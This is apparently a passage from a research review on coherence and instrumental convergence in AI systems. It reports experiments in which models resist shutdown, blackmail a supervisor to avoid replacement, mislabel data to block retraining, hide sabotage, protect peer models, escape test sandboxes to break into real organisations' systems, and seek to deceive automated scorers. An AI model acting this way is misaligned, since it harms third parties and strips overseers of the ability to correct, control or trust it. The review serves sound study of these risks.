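Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking might influence only the answers used to find it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models would do better work for an outcome they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among ways of saving lives, which differed in the nationality, religion or species of those saved. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

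The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, judged which of the two entries was better.

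| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other three rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. The last row shows that a promised outcome can affect that quality, but the effect may have come from training, since Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

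This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a motive for every kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show that preferences never affect what models do. A model might choose one task over another without being able or inclined to adjust its effort, or it might not believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

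In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and required them to start the one they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred scientific and technical work to real estate work.

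Training does not obviously explain all of these preferences. For instance, many people want AI systems to do tedious work, so developers have little reason to train models to avoid it. The clearest preference was for questions designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything. But an AI pipeline wrote those questions, while people wrote the others. The models preferred well-written questions in general, so differences in writing quality might explain part of this preference.

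More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences about questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of this trend came from weaker models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for work tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues reply that a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure reliability, but a model that simply stops favouring the first option becomes more consistent without gaining any new goal.

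These results support Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency increases with capability, but Ajayi and colleagues' results do not. The difference in methods may explain this. It is easier to be consistent about quite different tasks than about seven versions of one outcome, so the trend may hold only when the options differ clearly.

### Investments and moral judgments

Language models' investment choices also show a stable ranking, though the details vary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets with different average returns and risks. One asset might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with 20%.

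A language model calculates a score for each possible next piece of text. If the scores for answering "A" and "B" are u_A and u_B, the odds of choosing A are

P(A)/P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. For a single pair of options this is always possible, so the real test is whether the scores stay consistent when the options change.

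The models' preferences were coherent in most respects. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected assets that were both riskier and less profitable. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an asset to another place in the list, or adding a third asset that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The hummingbirds and gray jays described earlier showed a similar effect.

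Such a shift matters mainly when a model is nearly indifferent. Suppose τ is 1 and moving an asset down the list lowers its score by 0.5. If the asset originally scored 3 points higher than the other, the model's chance of choosing it falls from 95% to 92%. If it scored only 0.2 points higher, the chance falls from 55% to 43%, so the preference reverses. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, which suggests that developers can set at least this preference.

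*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found larger inconsistencies in numerical answers. It tested six models to see whether each model's answers to different kinds of question could all come from a single scale of dollar values. None of the models passed, and some of the disagreements between answers reversed which offer the model preferred.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The examples came in six groups, from more to less severe, and each model saw every group in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The model's choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of these sets, but it followed its ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8.

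The models were much more consistent than chance, since random choices between each pair of the seven violations would fit a ranking only about 1 time in 416. But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or changed which violations the model judged inconsistently. The models answered without reasoning, which may have made them less consistent.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen:

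| Violation judged worse | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B rather than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A rather than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, this model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging over the two orders still gives a consistent ranking of A, B and C. This resembles the case in which averaging 164 one-spike neurons produced a neuron that fired three spikes. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their method could hide the same kind of disagreement.

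### The same mistake ten times, or ten different ones

Many forecasts of catastrophe involve a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

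error-incoherence = variance/error.

Suppose the correct answer is 100, and three models each answer ten times.

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 91, 93, 95 and so on up to 109 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 100% |
| 97, 99, 101 and so on up to 115 | 36 | 33 | 69 | 48% |

The first model gives the same wrong answer ten times, as a system with a fixed wrong goal might. The second gives ten different wrong answers whose average is correct. The third shows some of both kinds of error.

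Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as answering questions about AI safety and fixing bugs in real software. The score for the software task depended on which automated tests the corrected program passed. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities instead of numerical answers.

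Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. They first sorted tasks by how long the models spent on them. Then they compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made smaller errors overall, but on hard questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. If the third model in the table reduced its squared bias from 36 to 4 and its variance from 33 to 16, its error would fall from 69 to 20, but its error-incoherence would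 rise from 48% to 80%.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves the bias unchanged. If the third model averaged four independent answers, its variance would drop to about 8 and its error-incoherence to 19%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini on GPQA. They point out that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because such a system usually can't undo an action and try again.

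### Learning to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also built a simple case in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small neural networks to imitate a program that walks to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The height of the surface is

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is the current position, a list of four numbers. The lowest point is at b, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned from 20,000 of the program's walks to predict the next step from the current position. Hägele and colleagues then let each network walk on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

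Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

This experiment supports their view less directly than it may seem. Each network always took the same step from the same position, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task. The networks also learned by copying a program that never strayed from its path. A network rewarded for reaching the lowest point might learn to correct its mistakes, and developers do use rewards to train language models to complete tasks.

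### What the critics say

Some critics object that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the main result. The comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, because the difficulty is the same. But a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model is answering. The association would then reflect the question, not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. When Hägele and colleagues set models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Claude Sonnet 4, which also suggests length alone is not the cause.

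Critics also complain that the technical term differs from the everyday meaning of "incoherence". A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero. An agent that pursues its goal very effectively has a value near 100% if its few small errors are random. The measure also ignores successes. A system that completes nine tasks out of ten may be strongly goal-directed in those nine, regardless of how it fails the tenth. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary to clarify that it describes errors.

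Bias on these tasks also does not necessarily indicate a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question has probably learned something false. A hidden goal would produce bias only if the test gave the system a chance to act on that goal, and a science exam offers few chances to do so.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. If training rewards the answer 110 when the developers wanted 100, a better model will learn to give 110 more reliably. Its variance will shrink while the error in the training goal remains, so almost all of its error could eventually be consistent. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which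 a system earns its reward without doing what the developers wanted.

Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, mainly on language models from the first half of that year, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ajayi and colleagues tested some of these newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These studies measured how consistent the models' choices were, so their results don't show whether the newer models' errors on long tasks are still mostly variance.

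### Training new preferences

The agent model assumes that a system has the same goals in different situations. When developers train an assistant to be honest or careful, they want it to stay that way in new situations, since they cannot train it on every situation it will meet. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the political preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it was not trained on.

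However, changing a model's fitted utilities may not change the rest of its behaviour. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently, but their work was no better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake. Developers would therefore need to test a trained preference in the situations where they want it to affect behaviour.

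## Have the behaviours that agent models forecast appeared in AI systems?

Omohundro and Bostrom forecast that capable AI systems would resist shutdown, protect their goals from change and gather resources, because these behaviours help with almost any goal. Language models have now done all three. Most cases come from simulations that researchers designed to provoke these behaviours, but in 2026 models also broke into the computers of real organizations during tests. How often models behave this way depends heavily on their training and the wording of the prompt, and there is little evidence that any model values survival for its own sake.

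### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

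Instructions to accept shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The results may differ because Palisade varied the position of its instructions as well as their wording.

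Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers applied a stricter standard. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down, so even stopping to save its answers was a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
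|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, though only for that prompt.

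The last row resembles the earlier case of the chess robot with no games left to win. The models resisted only when shutdown would interrupt their work, whereas a model that valued survival for its own sake might have resisted even after finishing. Either they resisted because staying on was useful for the task, or they could not tell which of two conflicting instructions mattered more to the user. Gemini's written reasoning gives some support for confusion as the cause. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

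The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. A critic replied in the comments on their post that the models had still worked out that staying on would help them finish the task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The critic argued that the clearer prompt worked only because the models gave more weight to explicit instructions, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful means to an end. A defender of the experiment agreed that the models reasoned this way about the given task but saw no evidence that they generally tend to preserve themselves.

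The critic also expects training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. Researchers could test that prediction on newer models. The evidence so far is narrow. Thorstad points out that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

### Blackmail and stories about AI

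Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested 16 models in scenarios where they could do serious harm. In one, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, and models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

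Ambiguous instructions explain these results less well than they explain the maths test. Some models used blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals, and explicit warnings in the prompt did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. For Claude 4, this training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it did not cover a model acting on its own with software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

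Several results support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, along with documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later training with rewards reduced misbehaviour further, which suggests that rewards had not caused it.

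These experiments do not prove that stories caused the blackmail, since good examples could suppress the behaviour even if it had another cause. Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also occur together, because a model that plays a scheming character will produce the plans that character would make.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples explained the reasons for that behaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant only advised people about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well.

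The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. This is weak evidence of a general change in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios similar to the tests. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

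### Protecting behaviour from retraining

Lynch and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on resistance to changed goals. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order. Some orders concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others mass surveillance of citizens. The models had to label whether Claude had followed the order, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

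In one version, the prompt added that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. In another version, developers would instead discourage whatever the graders labelled "compliant", so a wrong label would no longer protect the refusals. The error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to prevent the retraining.

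This resembles Omohundro's forecast, but the prompt did not specify whether the retraining would affect the model doing the labelling or another one. The models also had a moral objection to the retraining, whereas Omohundro expected an agent to protect any goal, good or bad. Most of the wrong labels disappeared when the models were allowed to object by declining to give a label. This third option reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 4.4% and Opus 4.8's to 16.7%.

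Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the first version (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But Lynch and colleagues chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models might react more strongly to different subjects.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in a different simulation, where it worked as a research agent on an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. In the scenario, it had already objected and its managers had overruled it. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once in 20 runs. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models because they had adjusted the scenario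 partly to find failures in Gemini.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents that could run commands and work unsupervised for long periods. Some got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

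METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found an unauthorized way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. They collected passwords, computing power and access to other systems, much as the agent model predicts.

The agents wanted these resources to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Many agents had concluded that they could not succeed honestly and were looking for a way to deceive the automatic scorer.

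Much of this effort was unnecessary. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but expected it to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting those answers. They gathered far more access than the task required because they mistakenly expected a check, which is different from gathering resources in case they prove useful for something else.

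OpenAI partly blames its own training. Models had sometimes been rewarded for getting around missing or broken tools, and over one training run they probed their surroundings without authorization more often. Agents were also more likely to use the message system when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The increase in probing during training is good evidence that rewards contributed, but it does not rule out instrumental reasoning, because the models may have learned from those rewards to reason about what would help them reach a goal.

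Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts in order to get information for the others. This seems to contradict the forecast of self-preservation, but some of these agents had little to lose because they had little time left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate depends on how often a test happened to lead a model to a real system, so it does not measure how willing the models were to access one without authorization.

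In all six runs, the prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the internet available. The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
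- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased test model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 also pursued an almost textbook instrumental goal. It needed an email account to complete its task and a phone number to open the account, so it tried to get money to pay for a number. It failed to get the money and found another way to register.

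Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but the false statement in the prompt supports it. The conclusion is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that it was attacking a real company.

More cases followed in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malicious software and another broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British safety evaluation in which agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online.

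### Companions, characters and wording

The agent model did not lead people to expect that AI systems would protect one another without an obvious benefit to themselves. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in California, led by Dawn Song. They gave seven AI models routine tasks, such as grading another model's performance, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done properly. The prompts neither asked the models to prevent the shutdown nor stressed the importance of any goal.

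All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Most of the others also acted in secret, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the work and argued that the shutdown was unethical. The models also protected some models that had been uncooperative, though less often.

The presence of another model also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and 1% when none was. Nobody had given these models a goal that required a partner, which could have been a reason to keep one. Song does not know why they behaved this way. Her team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for preservation.

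Role-playing also seems likely in a simulation that Lynch and colleagues based on a real incident in which an agent published an attack on a software developer. When its operator asked it to shut down, Gemini first copied its memory files to a public site, despite instructions to comply. It later made a secret copy and described itself as an autonomous agent. This is one of the clearest cases of apparent self-preservation, but Lynch and colleagues don't report how often it happened, and the scenario encouraged the model to continue playing a rebellious character.

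Small changes in a prompt's wording can also have large effects. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often models schemed, for example by pursuing a goal covertly. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested. In a Google DeepMind study described by Kahn, scheming almost disappeared when the prompt no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. The agent model can explain this, since a system with a stronger goal has more reason to remove obstacles.

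In *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, phrases that encouraged Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to think long-term and act independently had opposite effects in two different prompts. This result is more difficult to explain as the behaviour of an agent with fixed goals. If Gemini had such goals and the phrases only made it pursue them harder, the effect should have been in the same direction both times.

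Misbehaviour is also much rarer in some tests than in the most dramatic ones. *Gram* (2026) covers 17 simulated scenarios that gave Gemini models an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they took role-playing or the pursuit of a goal too far.

### A correct forecast and its mechanism

Omohundro and Bostrom described these behaviours years before any AI system was capable of them, which is a success for the agent model. But the forecast could be correct even if the behaviours have a different cause from the one the model predicts, just as many different wirings can produce the steps of the yeast cell cycle in the right order.

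Part of the predicted mechanism seems to exist. Models have written plans in which staying on, getting an account or finding a password would help them finish a task. It is less certain that a stable goal lies behind these plans. In the maths problems and the cybersecurity tests, the goal came from the task, and a different prompt could remove most of the behaviour. The wrong labels are better evidence of a lasting preference, because nobody had asked the models to protect the refusals.

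The cases probably do not all have the same cause. Clearer priorities stopped resistance in the maths test but did not reliably stop blackmail. Stories about well-behaved AIs did reduce blackmail. For the attack on Hugging Face, the most informative experiment would be to train a similar model without rewarding workarounds and give it the same impossible tasks.

There is little good evidence yet on whether more capable models resist more often, as Bostrom's view implies. Palisade's three most capable models resisted at very high rates, but the newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one to stop its attack. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the models also differed in their training. If models resist because they recognize that resistance is useful, better planning should lead them to resist in more situations, including ones that no instruction mentions. If they are mainly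 playing a character, changes to their training text should affect how often they resist more than capability does.

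## Which lessons from biology carry over to AI systems?

Biologists got testable numerical predictions from optimality models only after they specified the quantity an animal was assumed to maximize and the constraints it faced. People who forecast AI behaviour need to do the same. Lessons about what evolved creatures want carry over less well, because training shapes AI systems differently from how natural selection shapes animals. Researchers still disagree about whether more capable AI systems will fit the agent model better, partly because they define coherence differently.

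### Is rationality more like momentum or like fitness?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts momentum with biological fitness to describe a view he calls realism about rationality. Physicists can define momentum exactly, as mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Fitness is also a useful idea, but no biologist can write an equation for it in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum, so a simple and powerful theory could describe intelligent agents in general. Ngo doubts this, mainly because intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks.

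Ngo accepts that we predict one another well every day by assuming consistent beliefs and goals, but he asks whether the assumption still works for a much more intelligent agent. It might be like Newton's physics, which works far beyond everyday experience and fails only in extreme cases, or like a caveman's intuitions about moving objects, which would be no use in space. He later decided that the core disagreement is about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can tell us about the AI systems people are worried about. Philosophers similarly ask how much frictionless planes can tell us about real ones.

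One reply is that Ngo chose a poor example, because population genetics does make precise predictions. Suppose a large population of microbes has two variants, and one leaves 1% more offspring per generation than the other. The ratio of the first variant to the second then grows by 1% each generation, so the first needs about 460 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. Biologists have also built theories on fitness, such as the theory of when natural selection favors helping relatives.

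But someone has to measure the 1% advantage before the calculation can start. Population genetics describes exactly what follows from a difference in fitness, but explains little about which traits produce one. Similarly, the expected-utility theorem describes exactly what follows from an agent's utilities, but doesn't specify what they are. A theory of rational agents could therefore be as exact as population genetics and still not predict what a particular AI system will try to do.

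Another reply is that a class can be simple to describe even if its members are complicated. The physics of planets can explain which shapes of continent are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a theory might describe possible minds in general even if every actual mind is complicated. A sceptic objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. For example, the schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 steps are much more complicated.

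The two sides also disagree about how exact a theory must be before anyone can build on it. Engineers could build many layers of design on logic gates, up to search engines, because gates almost always do what the theory predicts. An inexact theory supports only conclusions that follow closely from it, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. On this view, an inexact theory of rationality might yield some useful observations about AI systems but not a method for building safe ones. Defenders reply that inexact theories of management make companies more productive, and that designers can make each layer tolerate some failures in the layer below.

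### Selection and gradient descent

Even a good theory of what evolution produces might not apply to neural networks. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. When an animal dies young, all its genes become slightly rarer together, whichever of them was at fault. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter (the numbers that determine what the network does) separately:

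new θ = θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the network's error on the training examples, and η sets the size of the step. For each parameter, ∇L gives the rate at which the error rises as that parameter increases. The update lowers parameters whose increase would raise the error and raises those whose increase would reduce it. This process doesn't require anything to die, and even a bad intermediate version of the network helps determine the next one.

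The technologist Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, that this difference undermines many expectations about AI. Every animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so survival shaped everything about its mind. A developer can store a network, copy it and start it when there is work to do. The network's survival is not part of its training objective, so Drexler expects systems that respond to requests and have no built-in drive to keep themselves running.

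Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cattle still try to stay alive, as their wild ancestors did. Language models may acquire something similar from text by people who wanted to live. Drexler acknowledges this and calls it mimicry. He thinks such learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than a basic drive. The blackmail experiments partly support him, since training on different stories greatly reduced the behaviour, although explicit warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop it.

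Drexler also overstates one contrast between AI development and evolution. He points out that AI developers can copy one another's inventions, whereas bats will never acquire the wings of birds. But bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another, so some lineages can also acquire traits that evolved in others.

He accepts the instrumental convergence thesis for systems that act on final goals, and names reinforcement learning (training by reward) as one way such behaviour could arise, but he claims that developers can avoid it. Some models could propose plans, people could choose among the plans, and other models could carry out limited tasks and check the results. He is right that one workable design is enough to refute the claim that all highly capable AI must be dangerous, but a forecaster also needs to know which designs developers will choose.

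### What long tasks reward

Many developers want systems that can work alone for a long time. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Training for this could reward the pursuit of goals even if nobody writes a goal such as survival into the objective.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step a model has a 1% chance of making an error that will ruin the task unless corrected. If the model corrects none of these errors, it will finish 37% of the time. If it learns to correct nine out of ten, it will finish 90% of the time. Training that rewards only finished tasks therefore favours models that keep returning to the task after a setback, which is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. If a model also finishes more often when it avoids being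 switched off or finds a missing password, training can reward those behaviours too. This may be why OpenAI's models probed their surroundings more often over one training run.

Natural selection also made animals avoid death without having survival as a stated objective, because dead animals leave no more offspring. But an animal that stays alive can usually have more young, whereas a model rewarded for one task gains nothing in training from running after the task ends. Drexler similarly writes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. Omohundro's chess robot disabled its off switch because it counted 1,000 future games, but a robot trained only to win its current game might not value later games.

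This fits the tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in the middle of a task but always accepted it afterwards, though confusion about the instructions could also explain the results. The distinction will matter less if developers train systems on tasks that last for weeks, because a system could then do a great deal to protect itself before finishing its task.

### Does capability bring coherence?

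The main argument that strong optimization makes agents appear coherent comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the summary in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, inconsistent preferences and beliefs lead to wasteful behaviour, such as an agent paying three dollars to end up where it started. If a person can predict a particular piece of waste in advance, it must be easy to find, so strong and general optimization should already have removed it. People should therefore not be able to predict any inconsistency in a highly optimized agent.

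This is a weaker claim than perfect rationality, since the agent may still have inconsistencies that no person could foresee. Yudkowsky also allowed for exceptions, such as a system that becomes powerful because someone runs fixed algorithms on far more computing power and stops it from improving itself. He gave a 75% chance that an AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization.

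Biology supports part of this argument. Bacteria that evolved on glycerol approached the predicted optimum. But selection is weak against mistakes that barely reduce fitness, which may be why great tits never switched sharply from one diet to the other. Training should likewise remove the inconsistencies that reduce reward and leave many of the rest. Language models that rank neighbouring steps of a ladder inconsistently probably lose little or no reward in training by doing so, so their failures on such tests are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

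Ngo raises a more basic objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Paying to end up where one started looks inconsistent only if the agent cares about nothing but the state of the world at each moment. This assumption excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that someone will read every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to show whether the goal has been met.

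An agent with such a goal cares about whole histories. But if whole histories count as outcomes, no behaviour is inconsistent, not even that of Grace's traveller, who paid to fly to Paris and back. Ngo therefore suggests judging how goal-directed a system is and admitting that the judgment is subjective. He has since lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence but not in the general argument.

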